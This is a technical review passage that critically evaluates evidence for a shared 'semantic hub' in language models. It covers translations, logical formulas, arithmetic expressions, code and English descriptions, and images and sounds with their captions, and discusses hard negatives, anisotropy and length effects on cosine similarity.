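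They then subtracted the average similarity of all other pairs from that of the exact translations. The gap was large in the early-middle layers and gradually fell to near zero. For news sentences, the gap was clearest later, in the middle layers. Matching number words could explain the earlier peak, since their influence should be greatest before the model has processed the expression much.

The pairs with the same value are more interesting because "5+3" and "two plus six" have no number in common. A model that places them near each other might have computed that both equal eight, but there are two other possible explanations.

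The 13,293 pairs with equal values include the 1,123 exact translations, so only 12,170 pairs express the same value in a different way. If the group's average similarity also includes the exact translations, they make up 8 percent of the pairs averaged. That alone would put the group's curve slightly above the one for pairs with different values.

The other explanation is that expressions with the same value tend to contain numbers of similar size. The second number in a sum is between 1 and 9, so two sums can only be equal if their first numbers are at most 8 apart. When two different sums have the same value, their first numbers share a tens digit about two-thirds of the time, as in "42+5" and "forty-four plus three", compared with about one time in ten when the values differ. The higher similarity could therefore come from a shared "forty", or from a rough encoding of size, even if the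 model never computed 47.

A better comparison would use expressions with slightly different values. If "42+5" is closer to "forty-four plus three", which also equals 47, than to "forty-four plus four", which equals 48, neither the word "forty" nor approximate size can easily explain the difference.

Wu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Llama-3 after prefixes such as "8=5+", which only one number can correctly complete. The numeral and the English word for it were about equally probable until around layer 25, after which the numeral was much more probable. So English number words are present in the intermediate layers, but they don't have the clear lead that English words had over Chinese ones. (Adding vectors for English number words can also change the model's answers, which is the subject of a later section.)

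### Sentences and their logical formulas

The second test used COGS, a dataset of artificially generated English sentences that Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020. Each sentence comes with a logical formula that describes its meaning. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the formula has four parts:

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `*cake(x4)` | x4 stands for the cake |
| `sell.agent(x1, Eleanor)` | Eleanor is the agent (the person who sells) in the sale, x1 |
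| `sell.recipient(x1, Evelyn)` | Evelyn is the recipient |
| `sell.theme(x1, x4)` | The cake is the theme (the thing sold) |

A semicolon follows the first part, and the word "AND" joins the other three.

Wu and colleagues first compared each sentence with its own formula and with formulas for other sentences. Its own formula was more similar, but it also contained the same names and nouns. They therefore built a hard negative, an unpaired item with the same surface features as the true partner but a different meaning. They did this by swapping the two names:

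`*cake(x4); sell.agent(x1, Evelyn) AND sell.recipient(x1, Eleanor) AND sell.theme(x1, x4)`

This formula means that Evelyn sold Eleanor the cake.

A method that counts words can't distinguish the two formulas. Suppose it represents each text by a vector whose coordinates record how often each word occurs. The sentence has five different words, so its vector has length √5. The formula has "sell" and "x1" three times each, "AND" and "x4" twice each, and six other words once, so its vector has length √32. The sentence and formula share "Eleanor", "Evelyn" and "cake", so the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 3/√160, or about 0.24. Swapping the names changes none of these counts, so the cosine with the wrong formula is also 0.24. The cosine is 0 with a formula that shares no words with the sentence, such as one for "Liam ate a sandwich".

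The word counter would therefore pass the test against random formulas, with a gap of 0.24, but its gap against the swapped formula would be exactly 0.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 2,233 sentences with two proper names, using formulas with the names swapped. On average, sentences were still more similar to the correct formula. Word counts can't explain this, but the order of the names could. For example, Eleanor comes before Evelyn in both the sentence and the correct formula, but after Evelyn in the swapped one, so a method that only matched the order of the names would also rate the correct formula as more similar.

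To deal with this, Wu and colleagues also shuffled the parts of the formula. The recipient could now come first and the agent last, so the order of the names no longer indicated which formula was correct. The results showed the same trend.

BLOOM was the exception, with results little better than chance. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because it is arguably the weakest of the models, with an older architecture and less training text, but one weak model isn't enough to show that the results are linked to ability. BLOOM had shown a clear gap between translations and random pairs of news sentences, so a model can do well on that easier test and still score close to chance on a harder one.

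### What the swapped names leave open

The shuffled formulas are the strongest evidence in the paper that similarity depends on more than a list of words. They don't show how much more, because the results are averages and the wrong formula could still often be closer than the right one.

The formulas also contain English names, nouns and verbs, along with labels such as "agent" and "recipient" that occur in ordinary English, so the test is closer to comparing two styles of English than to comparing English with Chinese. And because a program generated the sentences from a limited set of patterns, simple rules could pair many of them with their formulas. For example, a model could match the first name in a sentence to the name after "agent". COGS contains similar numbers of active and passive sentences, so this rule is unreliable over the whole dataset, but it would still work for the active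 ones.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues looked for information about roles at individual words. They applied the logit lens to Llama-3 just before a name and compared the probabilities of "agent", "recipient" and "theme". "Agent" was almost always the most probable, whatever the name's role. After they subtracted each label's average probability, the correct label ranked highest for all three roles. They didn't find this pattern in Llama-2.

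Tests in plain English suggest that roles only weakly influence similarity. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive version that has the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a version that swaps the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models they tested, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the sentence with swapped roles was more similar to the original than the passive was. They had standardised every coordinate before computing the cosines, so a few very large coordinates are unlikely to explain this. Human participants, by contrast, rated the passive as more similar.

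This doesn't contradict the COGS result. The correct and swapped formulas have the same format, so even a little information about roles can make the correct one closer on average. In the English test, that information has to outweigh the effect of changing from active to passive, and it doesn't. Denning and colleagues found attention heads (parts of the attention step) that tracked roles well in BERT, the only model where they looked for them. A model can therefore track who did what to whom with little effect on the cosine between whole sentences.

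### Random and hard negatives compared

Many researchers still use random unpaired items, which make the test easier because a model can often tell them from the true partner by topic alone. For example, *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) compares translated questions with different, randomly chosen questions in the same language.

Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, shows how much controlling for shared words can matter. Deng compared paraphrases with non-paraphrases, using pairs of English sentences that had nearly the same words and matching the two groups for word overlap. By chance, a randomly chosen paraphrase pair would have a higher cosine than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair 50 percent of the time. The rate was 53 percent in the middle layers of Llama-3 and ranged from 52 to 63 percent for the other language models.

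Deng also trained a small neural network to compare the hidden states of two sentences that a language model had processed separately. On the same scale, it scored 98 to 99 percent at telling true partners from random ones, using hidden states from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. But when he trained it to tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases, it scored only 46 to 58 percent with up to 20,000 training pairs, for every language model he tested. With 49,000 pairs, it scored about 70 percent for most language models and 87 percent for the largest. The hidden states therefore contain some information about whether two sentences are paraphrases, but it is hard to extract, and cosine similarity mostly doesn't capture it.

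The language models distinguished the sentences better when they processed both together. A simple classifier trained on a hidden state from Llama-3 scored 90 percent when the two sentences were in one input. Deng concludes that a model compares the meanings of two sentences when it processes them together, and that their separate vectors don't store the result. The study is a preprint by one researcher and covers only one narrow kind of difference in meaning. If the conclusion is right, a failed similarity test shows little about whether a model can detect a difference in meaning.

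The choice of unpaired items may also affect which layers look most like a semantic hub. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared a sentence a with a paraphrase p and a distractor d that shares many of its words but has a different meaning. A layer passes for this triplet if

cos(a, p) > the larger of cos(a, d) and cos(p, d).

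They tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and found failures at every depth. With mean-pooled vectors, performance often dipped in the middle layers and recovered later. With vectors from the last position, it stagnated or improved only slowly over the same layers. Yet the gap in similarity between translations and random pairs tends to be largest in the middle layers. The translation experiments used other models and pairs of languages, so the results aren't directly comparable, but having the largest gap doesn't show that a layer is best at representing exact meaning.

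The closest equivalent to the COGS test across two natural languages comes from Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025), in *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*. They had GPT-4 write four distractors for each German and French news sentence, with similar structure and wording but a different meaning. In one example, a party adopts its programme for the European elections, and in a distractor it refuses the programme. They checked 200 distractors in each language by hand and found that over 98 percent met these criteria.

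A model passed the test for a sentence if the sentence had a higher cosine similarity to its translation than to any of four distractors. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. Five models passed for 87 to 94 percent of sentences on average, so similarity across languages can reflect fairly fine differences in meaning. However, these were embedding models, which developers train to give similar texts similar vectors. The best one, LaBSE, learned by ranking correct translations above wrong ones. A model trained only to predict text may do much worse.

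Michail and colleagues also looked at distractors that differed from the correct translation by a single word. Replacing a proper noun reduced similarity more than replacing any other type of word, in both languages and all five models. If ordinary language models behave the same way, names could account for much of the difference in similarity between translated pairs of news sentences and random pairs.

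For languages with little training text, the difference between easy and hard negatives may be larger. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a classifier on English hidden states to recognise harmful requests and applied it to nine other languages. They measured how often it scored a harmful request above a harmless one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. On hidden states from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier did so at least 97 percent of the time in every language when the harmless requests were unrelated to the harmful ones. When the harmless requests resembled harmful ones, the figure stayed above 96 percent in French, Spanish and Mandarin but fell to 79 percent in Telugu and Swahili and 56 percent in Amharic.

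Poor machine translation may explain part of the fall in Amharic, but Telugu did much worse than Vietnamese and Arabic with translations of similar measured quality. The paper also describes its hard examples inconsistently, once calling the harmful requests safe, so the exact figures may be unreliable. A trained classifier can also use information that cosine similarity misses. Even so, the high cosines for low-resource languages such as Jinghpaw would be more convincing if they stayed above those for sentences with the same words but a different meaning.

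## Program code and English descriptions

A program and an English description of it can mean the same thing while sharing few words. For example, a Python function that returns `a * b` matches the description "multiply two numbers". Code could therefore show whether models represent meanings or only vocabulary. But Wu and colleagues did not compare paired and unpaired items for code. They considered pairing functions with their specifications, but found the match often too abstract and inexact to appear as similar vectors.

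They give no figures for this. It counts somewhat against the hypothesis, because they did run the test on photographs and captions, which don't match exactly either. Their similarity evidence for code comes instead from the logit lens, which compares a hidden state with single words. (They also changed the output of Python's "range" call, which a later section covers.)

### English words inside Python programs

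Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-2 while it processed MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python programs. One program contained a list that began `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0`. After the second comma, the closest word in the intermediate layers was "and", which is how an English list might continue.

They then checked all 6,923 such commas in the programs and their unit tests. In the middle layers, "and" was more probable than the actual next token, but in the final layers it was less probable. "And" was also more probable than the baselines "or" and "not".

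The other experiment used function calls. The definition of `range` names its arguments "start", "end" and "step", while a call contains specific values, as in `range(0, n)`. For 540 arguments, Wu and colleagues tested whether the hidden state just before the argument was closer to the argument's name or to the expression used in the call. The name was closer in the early and middle layers, and the expression was closer only at the end. They left out Llama-3 because its tokenizer often merges the preceding bracket or comma with part of the argument.

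The comma experiment is weaker evidence for a shared space than a gap in similarity between matched and unmatched pairs of programs and descriptions would be. In the experiment, "and" is the expected word for every list. A model could favour "and" after commas because the two often occur together in English, without representing what the program does. Commas outside lists would have been a useful comparison.

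The preference for "and" more likely comes from English than from Python. "And", "or" and "not" are also Python keywords, but Python's grammar forbids "and" directly after a comma in a list and allows "not".

The argument names are harder to interpret. They are part of Python code as well as English words, and if a program defines the function, the name has already appeared in the input, so the model might be repeating it from the definition. To show that the hidden state encodes the role of a particular argument, one would need to compare its name with the names of the function's other arguments.

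### English as a pivot between programming languages

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the logit-lens analysis to seven programming languages in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*: C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python. They had CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translate programs between these languages after showing them four short examples of translated code. At each layer, they took the ten most probable tokens and checked which were English words and which were keywords in any of 22 programming languages.

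In the first half of the layers, both groups had probabilities near zero. From about layer 15, both became more probable than the correct next token, then declined as the correct token's probability rose. English words had the highest probability overall. Among individual programming languages, the output language ranked highest, followed by languages such as C++ and C#. In a separate example, CodeLlama translated a loop from Java to Rust, where two dots mark a range of numbers. Words such as "interval", "until" and "ten" appeared in the intermediate layers, although none of them is a keyword in Java or Rust.

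Kargaran and colleagues conclude that the models pass through English when they produce code, as they do for other natural languages, but that programming languages also contribute to the space in the middle layers. However, the method favours English because the English words came from a dictionary, while a programming language has a limited set of keywords. A randomly chosen token is therefore much more likely to count as English. C++ and C# have some of the largest keyword sets, which could explain their lead in the same way. Many keywords, such as "if", "while" and "return", are also English words.

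Another of their experiments suggests that code depends less on English than this implies. Among English and 11 programming languages, they looked for neurons active mainly for one or two, then set those neurons to zero. They found English neurons whose removal made English text harder to predict but had little effect on code. Such neurons are hard to find when English is compared with natural languages such as French, because removing English neurons tends to harm those languages too. But the English text came from Wikipedia and the code from GitHub, so some of the neurons may respond to encyclopaedic topics rather than to English.

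### Programs compared with other programs

Kargaran and colleagues also measured how closely the programming languages align with one another, using 581 programs available in all seven. Their score, MEXA, is a retrieval test that works in both directions. Let c_ij be the cosine similarity between program i in one language and program j in another. A pair of matching programs passes if

c_ii > the largest of c_ij and c_ji over all j ≠ i,

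and the score is the share of pairs that pass. English was not part of this comparison.

C# had the best alignment overall, with Java and the other C-family languages slightly behind. Python had the worst, and its closest match was JavaScript. Scores rose through most of the network and averaged about 0.9 just before the final layer, whereas translations of ordinary sentences tend to be most alike in the middle layers.

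The programs came from GeeksforGeeks, a website whose solutions to a given problem have the same structure and variable names in every language. A distinctive variable name might be enough to identify the right program, so the scores may depend heavily on shared words. This might also explain why the scores stay high so late in the network.

Wu, who led the semantic hub paper, and a different group of colleagues ran the paired-against-unpaired test on code in *Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They used 312 programs, each with a Go, PHP and Ruby version, and several further-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model each program twice in a row and averaged the hidden states over the second copy, so that every position could receive information from the whole program. The similarity gap between paired and unpaired programs and the retrieval accuracy were both highest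 in the middle layers.

Both measures were also higher after training on eight programming languages than after training on one, and highest when the same problems appeared in all eight, even though none of the eight was Go, PHP or Ruby. The version trained on matching programs was also best at applying what it later learned in one programming language to others. Training on examples with the same meaning therefore seems to strengthen the shared space, which may help with transfer. But shared words could again account for part of the gap, because a language model had translated the test programs, probably keeping many names, and the unpaired programs were random.

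### Longer inputs have more similar vectors

Solutions to the same problem can differ greatly in length, which affects the cosine similarity of mean-pooled vectors whatever the programs mean. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive this from a simple model in which each hidden state is a vector μ common to all inputs plus random noise:

h_i = μ + σε_i,

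where σ is the size of the noise and each of the d coordinates of ε_i has mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging over n positions leaves μ unchanged but divides the typical size of the noise by √n. Longer inputs therefore lie closer to μ, and so have higher cosines with every other input. For two unrelated inputs with m and n positions, the expected cosine is roughly

1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖².

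In a simulation, Mitra and Kumar used 4,096 dimensions, a common vector of length 10 and σ = 1, which gives a ρ of about 41. With these values, the formula gives the following cosines for two unrelated inputs of equal length:

| Positions in each input | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |

The vectors in this example have no meaning at all, so the increase comes entirely from averaging.

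Mitra and Kumar tested four code models on 164 problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They measured how much closer the other languages were to Python than to each other. The ratio of the shortest solution's length to the longest's explained 52 to 75 percent of the variation in this score between problems. They conclude that Python appears central only because its programs are short.

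This doesn't follow from their formula, which gives shorter programs lower cosines. Python also scored higher in their data on problems where the solutions had similar lengths. Length clearly distorts the score, but the formula can't explain why Python would look central.

The problem also affects natural languages. In Mistral 7B, the ratio of lengths explained 23 percent of the variation in cosine similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33 percent for German. The mean-pooled comparisons of languages in earlier sections may therefore partly reflect how many tokens each language needs. The formula doesn't apply directly to vectors taken from the last position, because they aren't averages.

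### English and code after correcting for anisotropy and length

Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, compared code with English while correcting for both problems. They took accepted solutions from programming competitions and kept the shortest one for each problem and language. This gave them 7,735 solutions in 11 programming languages, along with 961 English problem descriptions. They mean-pooled the hidden states of three models and first measured how serious the two problems were:

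| Model | Parameters | Random-pair cosine across layers | Strongest rank correlation between code length and code-English similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 145 million | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| CodeLlama | 7 billion | 0.74 to 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 0.84 to 0.95 | 0.96 |

Even in the best layer of the best model, two random programs had an average cosine of 0.74. In one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, the rank correlation between the 11 programming languages' average code length and their similarity to English was close to 1 in size. Ordering the languages by length would almost reproduce their ordering by similarity, or its reverse. Diera and colleagues don't report whether the correlation was positive or negative. Length was less strongly correlated with similarity between programming languages, with correlations of at most 0.49.

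To correct for anisotropy, Diera and colleagues subtracted the average of all the items in a comparison from each one. In the model of Mitra and Kumar, this would also solve the problem of length, because subtracting μ leaves only noise, which has an average cosine of about 0 between unrelated inputs of any length. But real programs of different lengths also differ in content. A long Rust solution may contain declarations that a short Python one doesn't need, and subtracting the same average from both doesn't remove that difference.

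They therefore kept only solutions of 200 to 800 characters. Before this, average length ranged from 279 characters in Python to 1,705 in Rust. Afterwards, the longest average was 1.6 times the shortest. But the filtered sample contains unusually long Python programs and unusually short Rust ones, and it keeps just 23 percent of the Rust solutions.

With both corrections, no programming language was central in all three models. Python and Ruby were consistently close to each other, but C and C++ formed a clear pair in only two of the models. Earlier studies, including the one by Kargaran and colleagues, had placed C-family languages or Go at the centre. The order of similarity to English was more consistent, with Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript closest in all three models and Java, C, C++ and Go furthest. Shared words don't explain this order, because Java had the most words in common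 with the descriptions.

However, these results don't show that programs lie near their own descriptions. Diera and colleagues paired each program with randomly chosen descriptions, 200 times over, and averaged the cosines. The average over all possible pairs depends only on the centres of the two groups:

average of cos(x_i, e_j) over all i and j = x̄ · ē,

where x̄ is the average of the program vectors and ē the average of the description vectors, after scaling every vector to length 1. If someone shuffled the descriptions so that every program had the wrong one, the score would stay the same. In the similarity test, this quantity is the baseline to subtract from the paired average. It measures how close Ruby as a whole is to English as a whole, which could reflect style or layout as much as meaning.

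Diera and colleagues did subtract the similarity of random pairs from that of true pairs when they compared programs with programs. Solutions to the same problem were more similar than solutions to different problems, most clearly in the middle and later layers. This result agrees with *Parallel-SFT* and *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), the latter of which looked for layers whose vectors stay similar when variable names or the programming language change. Diera and colleagues cite that study as evidence that similarity across programming languages peaks in the middle layers.

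Comparing the cosine similarity of paired and unpaired code and English would be an easy test if the unpaired descriptions were chosen at random. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), models had to decide whether a description matched a piece of code, and they rejected every randomly chosen description. A harder test would use wrong descriptions that closely resemble the right ones (hard negatives), such as "return the smallest number" for code that returns the largest.

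### Retrieval through a third language

Diera and colleagues also ran a retrieval test, in which the correct match between a description and a program does matter. They asked whether a third programming language, the pivot, could help to match items from two other data types. For each data type, they found the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that best moved its vectors onto the pivot's vectors for the same problems. If A holds the vectors of one data type and B the pivot's vectors for the same problems, with one row per problem and each set centred on its own mean, the rotation R minimises

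‖AR − B‖,

the overall distance between matching rows. Because R is a rotation, it changes neither the lengths of the centred vectors nor the angles between them.

Suppose two English descriptions have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the matching programs have the vectors (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Both matching pairs have a cosine of 0, and the second description is identical to the wrong program. But rotating the program vectors 90 degrees clockwise makes every matching pair identical. A retrieval test would then give a perfect score, even though the original vectors fail the similarity test. Success after a rotation therefore shows that two data types have a similar internal layout, but it doesn't show that matching items lie near each other in the model.

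Diera and colleagues fitted the rotations on one set of problems and tested them on 100 others. For each description or program, they ranked 100 candidate solutions in the target language by cosine similarity. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct solution. Always ranking it first would give 1, always ranking it seventh would give 0.14, and random ordering would give about 0.05.

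| Pivot | From code to code | From English to code |
|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 0.217 | 0.141 |
| Python | 0.197 | 0.124 |
| JavaScript | 0.221 | 0.109 |
| C++ | 0.204 | 0.107 |
| PHP | 0.208 | 0.102 |
| Java | 0.198 | 0.091 |
| Rust | 0.187 | 0.084 |

Many pivots worked about equally well between programming languages. Ruby and Python were the best pivots from English to code, and they remained the top two when the number of dimensions was varied. Diera and colleagues conclude that Python is special because it is close to English, rather than because it is the centre of all programming languages.

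The scores from English to code are low in absolute terms, and with Rust as the pivot they are not far above chance. This suggests that descriptions and programs have only loosely similar layouts, but the rotations may also have been inaccurate, since only 107 problems were available to fit the ones between programming languages. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder did somewhat better, averaging 0.164 from English to code compared with 0.132 for the original.

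Matching English to code directly, without rotation, gave lower scores than using a pivot. This is a problem for the strong form of the semantic hub hypothesis, in which inputs with the same meaning are already close without any transformation. Part of the improvement may come from centring each data type separately, which removes a constant shift between English and code. Either way, the vectors match better after a correction that the model doesn't make. The test also doesn't show that models convert English into Ruby internally, because Diera and colleagues imposed the pivot from outside.

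A model can carry information from an instruction into code. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 26 instruction-tuned models received a programming instruction and then lost direct access to it. The models that were best at coding could still write correct programs from the hidden states at later positions. Those states must contain much of the instruction's meaning, but this could be true even if the instruction and the finished program had very different vectors.

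## Images with captions and sounds with labels

Unless a photograph contains text, it shares no words with its caption, so shared names and numbers can't explain why a model gives the two similar vectors, as they might in tests on text and code. But in most models, a separate network processes the image before the language model does, and the similarity may come from that network if it has already learned which images and words go together.

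### How a language model reads an image

Most language models that accept images consist of an image encoder, a connector and an ordinary language model. The encoder computes a vector for each patch of the image, and the connector, a small network, converts each vector to the length of the language model's word vectors. PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model from Google, converts a 448-by-448-pixel image into 1,024 vectors, one for each 14-by-14-pixel patch.

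LLaVA, for example, connects an existing image encoder to an existing language model, and its developers trained the combination to write text about images. Meta's Chameleon represents an image as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. It uses a single transformer that learned from image and text tokens together, with no separate image encoder like LLaVA's.

Wu and colleagues tested both models. They stress that neither was explicitly trained to produce similar vectors for images and text, and they conclude that any similarity emerged from learning to predict the next token. They contrast this with CLIP, a pair of OpenAI encoders, one for images and one for text, that were trained to give an image's vector a higher cosine with the vector of its own caption than with those of other captions.

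LLaVA's image encoder normally comes from CLIP, so it has learned from language before LLaVA's own training begins, as Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. LLaVA's language model is a different network from CLIP's text encoder, so the connector still has to learn to translate between the image encoder and the language model, and the similarity in LLaVA isn't trivial. But the encoder makes this translation easier by bringing out the features of an image that captions tend to mention, so some of the closeness between images and captions in LLaVA may already be present in the encoder's output. Chameleon doesn't use CLIP's encoder, so its results are better evidence of what a language model learns by itself.

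### Photographs and captions in LLaVA and Chameleon

Wu and colleagues took 1,000 photographs and their captions from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that people described in a sentence, and measured the similarity gap in the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA and Chameleon. In both models, photographs were closer to their own captions than to other captions. The paper plots the gap for each layer but doesn't state its size or, as with the translations, adjust it for anisotropy.

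A model that registered only "food" or "street" could tell most of the mismatched captions from the right one. A stricter test would use hard negatives, which are mismatched captions that closely resemble the right one. Winoground, for example, has images with captions that are worded alike but differ in meaning. Gideoni and colleagues list it among the tasks that people find easy and models that read images find difficult. That difficulty concerns the models' answers rather than their cosines, but it casts doubt on whether the gap in cosine between matched and mismatched pairs would remain in such a test.

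Wu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to single image patches. They gave LLaVA images in one solid colour (red, green, blue or black), each of which the model splits into 576 patches. In some intermediate layers, the closest token in the whole vocabulary was the right colour word for more than 20 percent of the patches.

The prompt could have contributed to this. It asked for the colour in the image, and the question came before the image, so every patch could receive information from the word "color". Wu and colleagues used the word "white" as a baseline, which should rise as well if the question merely favours colour words in general. They conclude that the patches are close to the words for their own colours. (They also replaced patches with vectors for colour words to change the model's answers, which a later section covers.)

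For real photographs, they summed the logit-lens probabilities of the caption's nouns and averaged the result over all patches. In both models, the nouns from the right caption were more probable than those from a wrong one. This was an easy comparison, because they chose the wrong caption that shared the fewest nouns with the right one.

A more precise version of the test used labels for the objects in each patch of a photograph. If a dog filled more than half of a patch, for example, the test compared the probability of "dog" with that of a random label. In LLaVA, the right label was much more probable. In Chameleon, it was more probable in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. Chameleon, which does not use CLIP's encoder, therefore has a similarity gap for whole images but shows little sign of object names at the right places. This is consistent with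 CLIP supplying much of the detail in LLaVA, although the two models differ in many other ways.

### Sounds and labels in SALMONN

For sound, Wu and colleagues used SALMONN, a language model with added audio encoders, and 1,000 ten-second clips from the VGGSound dataset. Each clip has a short label such as "duck quacking" or "playing cello". In the intermediate layers, clips were more similar to their own labels than to the labels of other clips. The paper again plots the gap but doesn't give a number for it.

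A label of two or three words names a category of sound rather than a particular recording. The result therefore shows that the model separates duck sounds from cello sounds. It can't show whether the model also represents the differences between two duck recordings in a way that matches fuller descriptions of them.

The logit lens gave a similar result. Words from a clip's own label were more probable than words from a random label that shared no words with it. LLaVA's vectors correspond to image patches, but SALMONN's audio vectors don't correspond to identifiable moments in the clip, so Wu and colleagues couldn't check whether "quacking" becomes more probable when the duck quacks. As with LLaVA, the encoders were trained separately before being connected to the language model, and the test doesn't distinguish their contribution from that of the later layers.

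### What a caption leaves out

A caption conveys much less of an image than a translation conveys of a sentence, which is nearly everything. "A bird on a branch" fits thousands of photographs and leaves out the kind of bird, the light and the background. Even a model with a perfect semantic hub should therefore give a photograph and its caption somewhat different vectors, unless it discards whatever the caption doesn't mention. So a small gap in cosine similarity between paired and unpaired data is weaker evidence against a shared space for captioned images than for translations.

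He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, compared image models that had never seen text with language models that had never seen images. They could not use the cosine directly because the models were trained separately. Instead, they fitted a linear map that predicts one model's vectors from the other's, and measured how closely the predictions for new items correlated with the real vectors. Averaging the vectors of several captions for the same image improved the predictions, up to about ten captions, but averaging captions from the wrong images did not help.

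The predictions were best between the middle-to-late layers of both models. Some of the match between images and text therefore doesn't depend on training a model on both, because the two kinds of data describe the same world. He and colleagues describe the match as truly semantic, partly because it weakened when they shuffled the words of a caption, but this happened only when they predicted text vectors from images. Random word order makes text vectors vary in ways that no image could predict, which would lower the score by itself. When they predicted image vectors from text, the match didn't weaken if they shuffled the words or kept only the nouns. In that direction, the match seems to depend on which things a caption mentions and hardly at all on how they relate.

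Gideoni and colleagues argue that the difference in content sets a lasting limit on how well images and text can match. They define the similarity structure of a set of vectors as the dot products between all pairs of them. Let v_i be the vector for image i and w_i the vector for its caption. If v_i · v_j = w_i · w_j for every i and j, they prove, then a linear map that preserves lengths and angles takes every image vector to its caption vector. The reason is that, for any numbers a_i,

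‖Σ a_i v_i‖² = Σ a_i a_j (v_i · v_j) = Σ a_i a_j (w_i · w_j) = ‖Σ a_i w_i‖².

If the image vectors and caption vectors have the same similarity structure, then whenever a combination of image vectors adds up to zero, the same combination of caption vectors does too. A linear map from the image vectors to the caption vectors exists exactly when this condition holds. If the similarity structures differ, no map that preserves lengths and angles can match the two sets.

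Taken literally, the semantic hub hypothesis (v_i = w_i) requires the cosine between any two images to equal the cosine between their captions. In COCO, the two sets of cosines clearly differ. Gideoni and colleagues found two street scenes whose images have a cosine of 0.96 and whose captions have a cosine of 0.44. Two photographs of small birds on branches have captions with a cosine of 0.97 and images with a cosine of −0.06. For about 2 percent of pairs, the image and caption cosines differ by more than 0.4.

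To measure the typical difference between two models f and g, they used

D(f, g) = √(the average of (f(x) · f(y) − g(x) · g(y))² over pairs of items x and y),

where all vectors have length 1 and one model may receive an image while the other receives its captions. For two text models, D was 0.05. The table gives the other values as multiples of this.

| Vectors compared | Difference relative to two text models |
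|---|---|
| Captions in two text models | 1.0 |
| Images in two DINOv3 models | 1.3 |
| Images in CLIP and captions in CLIP | 2.9 |
| Images in DINOv3 and captions in a text model | 3.3 |
| Images in DINOv3 and images in CLIP | 10.9 |
| Captions in a text model and captions in CLIP | 11.2 |

Gideoni and colleagues emphasise that representations of images and captions differ about three times as much as those from two models of the same data type. They attribute this to the data, because even CLIP, which was trained to align images with captions, does only slightly better.

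The last two rows make this hard to accept as it stands. DINOv3 and CLIP differ more than three times as much on the same images as DINOv3 and a text model do on images and captions. Since the images are the same, the cause must lie in the models, and it is probably anisotropy. If CLIP's vectors lie in a narrow cone, all its cosines are high, and nearly all of them are far from the corresponding DINOv3 cosines. The comparisons that gave low values used closely related models (two sizes of DINOv3 and two versions of one small text model). For unrelated models with similar cones, the difference within a data type might be much closer to the difference between images and captions.

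The individual examples are more convincing than the averages, because someone who reads only the captions can't know that two birds look nothing alike. But these vectors come from separate embedding models, and a language model could change the similarity structure in its own layers, for instance by dropping visual details that captions rarely mention. The theorem's condition also requires an exact match. Two text models with slightly different cosines fail it too, and few people would conclude that they have nothing in common. The similarity test only requires that an image be closer to its own caption than to others, which is possible even when the similarity structures differ a lot.

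### Apples and oranges in Gemma 3

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) found that matches between images and words were hardest to recognise in the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. If the middle layers are the hub, matches should be easiest to recognise there. The researchers compared the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of apples, 100 of oranges and 100 images of random noise.

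For each word, they took the hidden state at that word and subtracted the average for 100 other words. For each image, they averaged its patch vectors and subtracted the average patch vector of a plain grey image. In roughly the first 15 layers, and again from about layer 22, "apple" was more similar to photographs of apples than to photographs of oranges, and the reverse held for "orange". In the layers between, the comparison was unreliable, and both words were more similar to random noise than to photographs of either fruit.

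The failure seems to come from averaging over all the patches, which loses information present in individual ones. When Wybitul and colleagues used only the patch most similar to the word, the right fruit scored highest in every layer, although by a smaller margin in the middle ones. They also tested InternVL 3 8B, another open model, and the right fruit scored highest in every layer with both methods.

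They suggest that Gemma's middle layers may process images in a more abstract form, removed from both the input and the output. They don't test this, and the results for InternVL suggest it is particular to Gemma. The choice of baseline may also contribute. Subtracting a grey image leaves whatever distinguishes photographs in general from a blank surface. Photographs of apples and oranges would share this component, and where it is large it could dominate the cosines.

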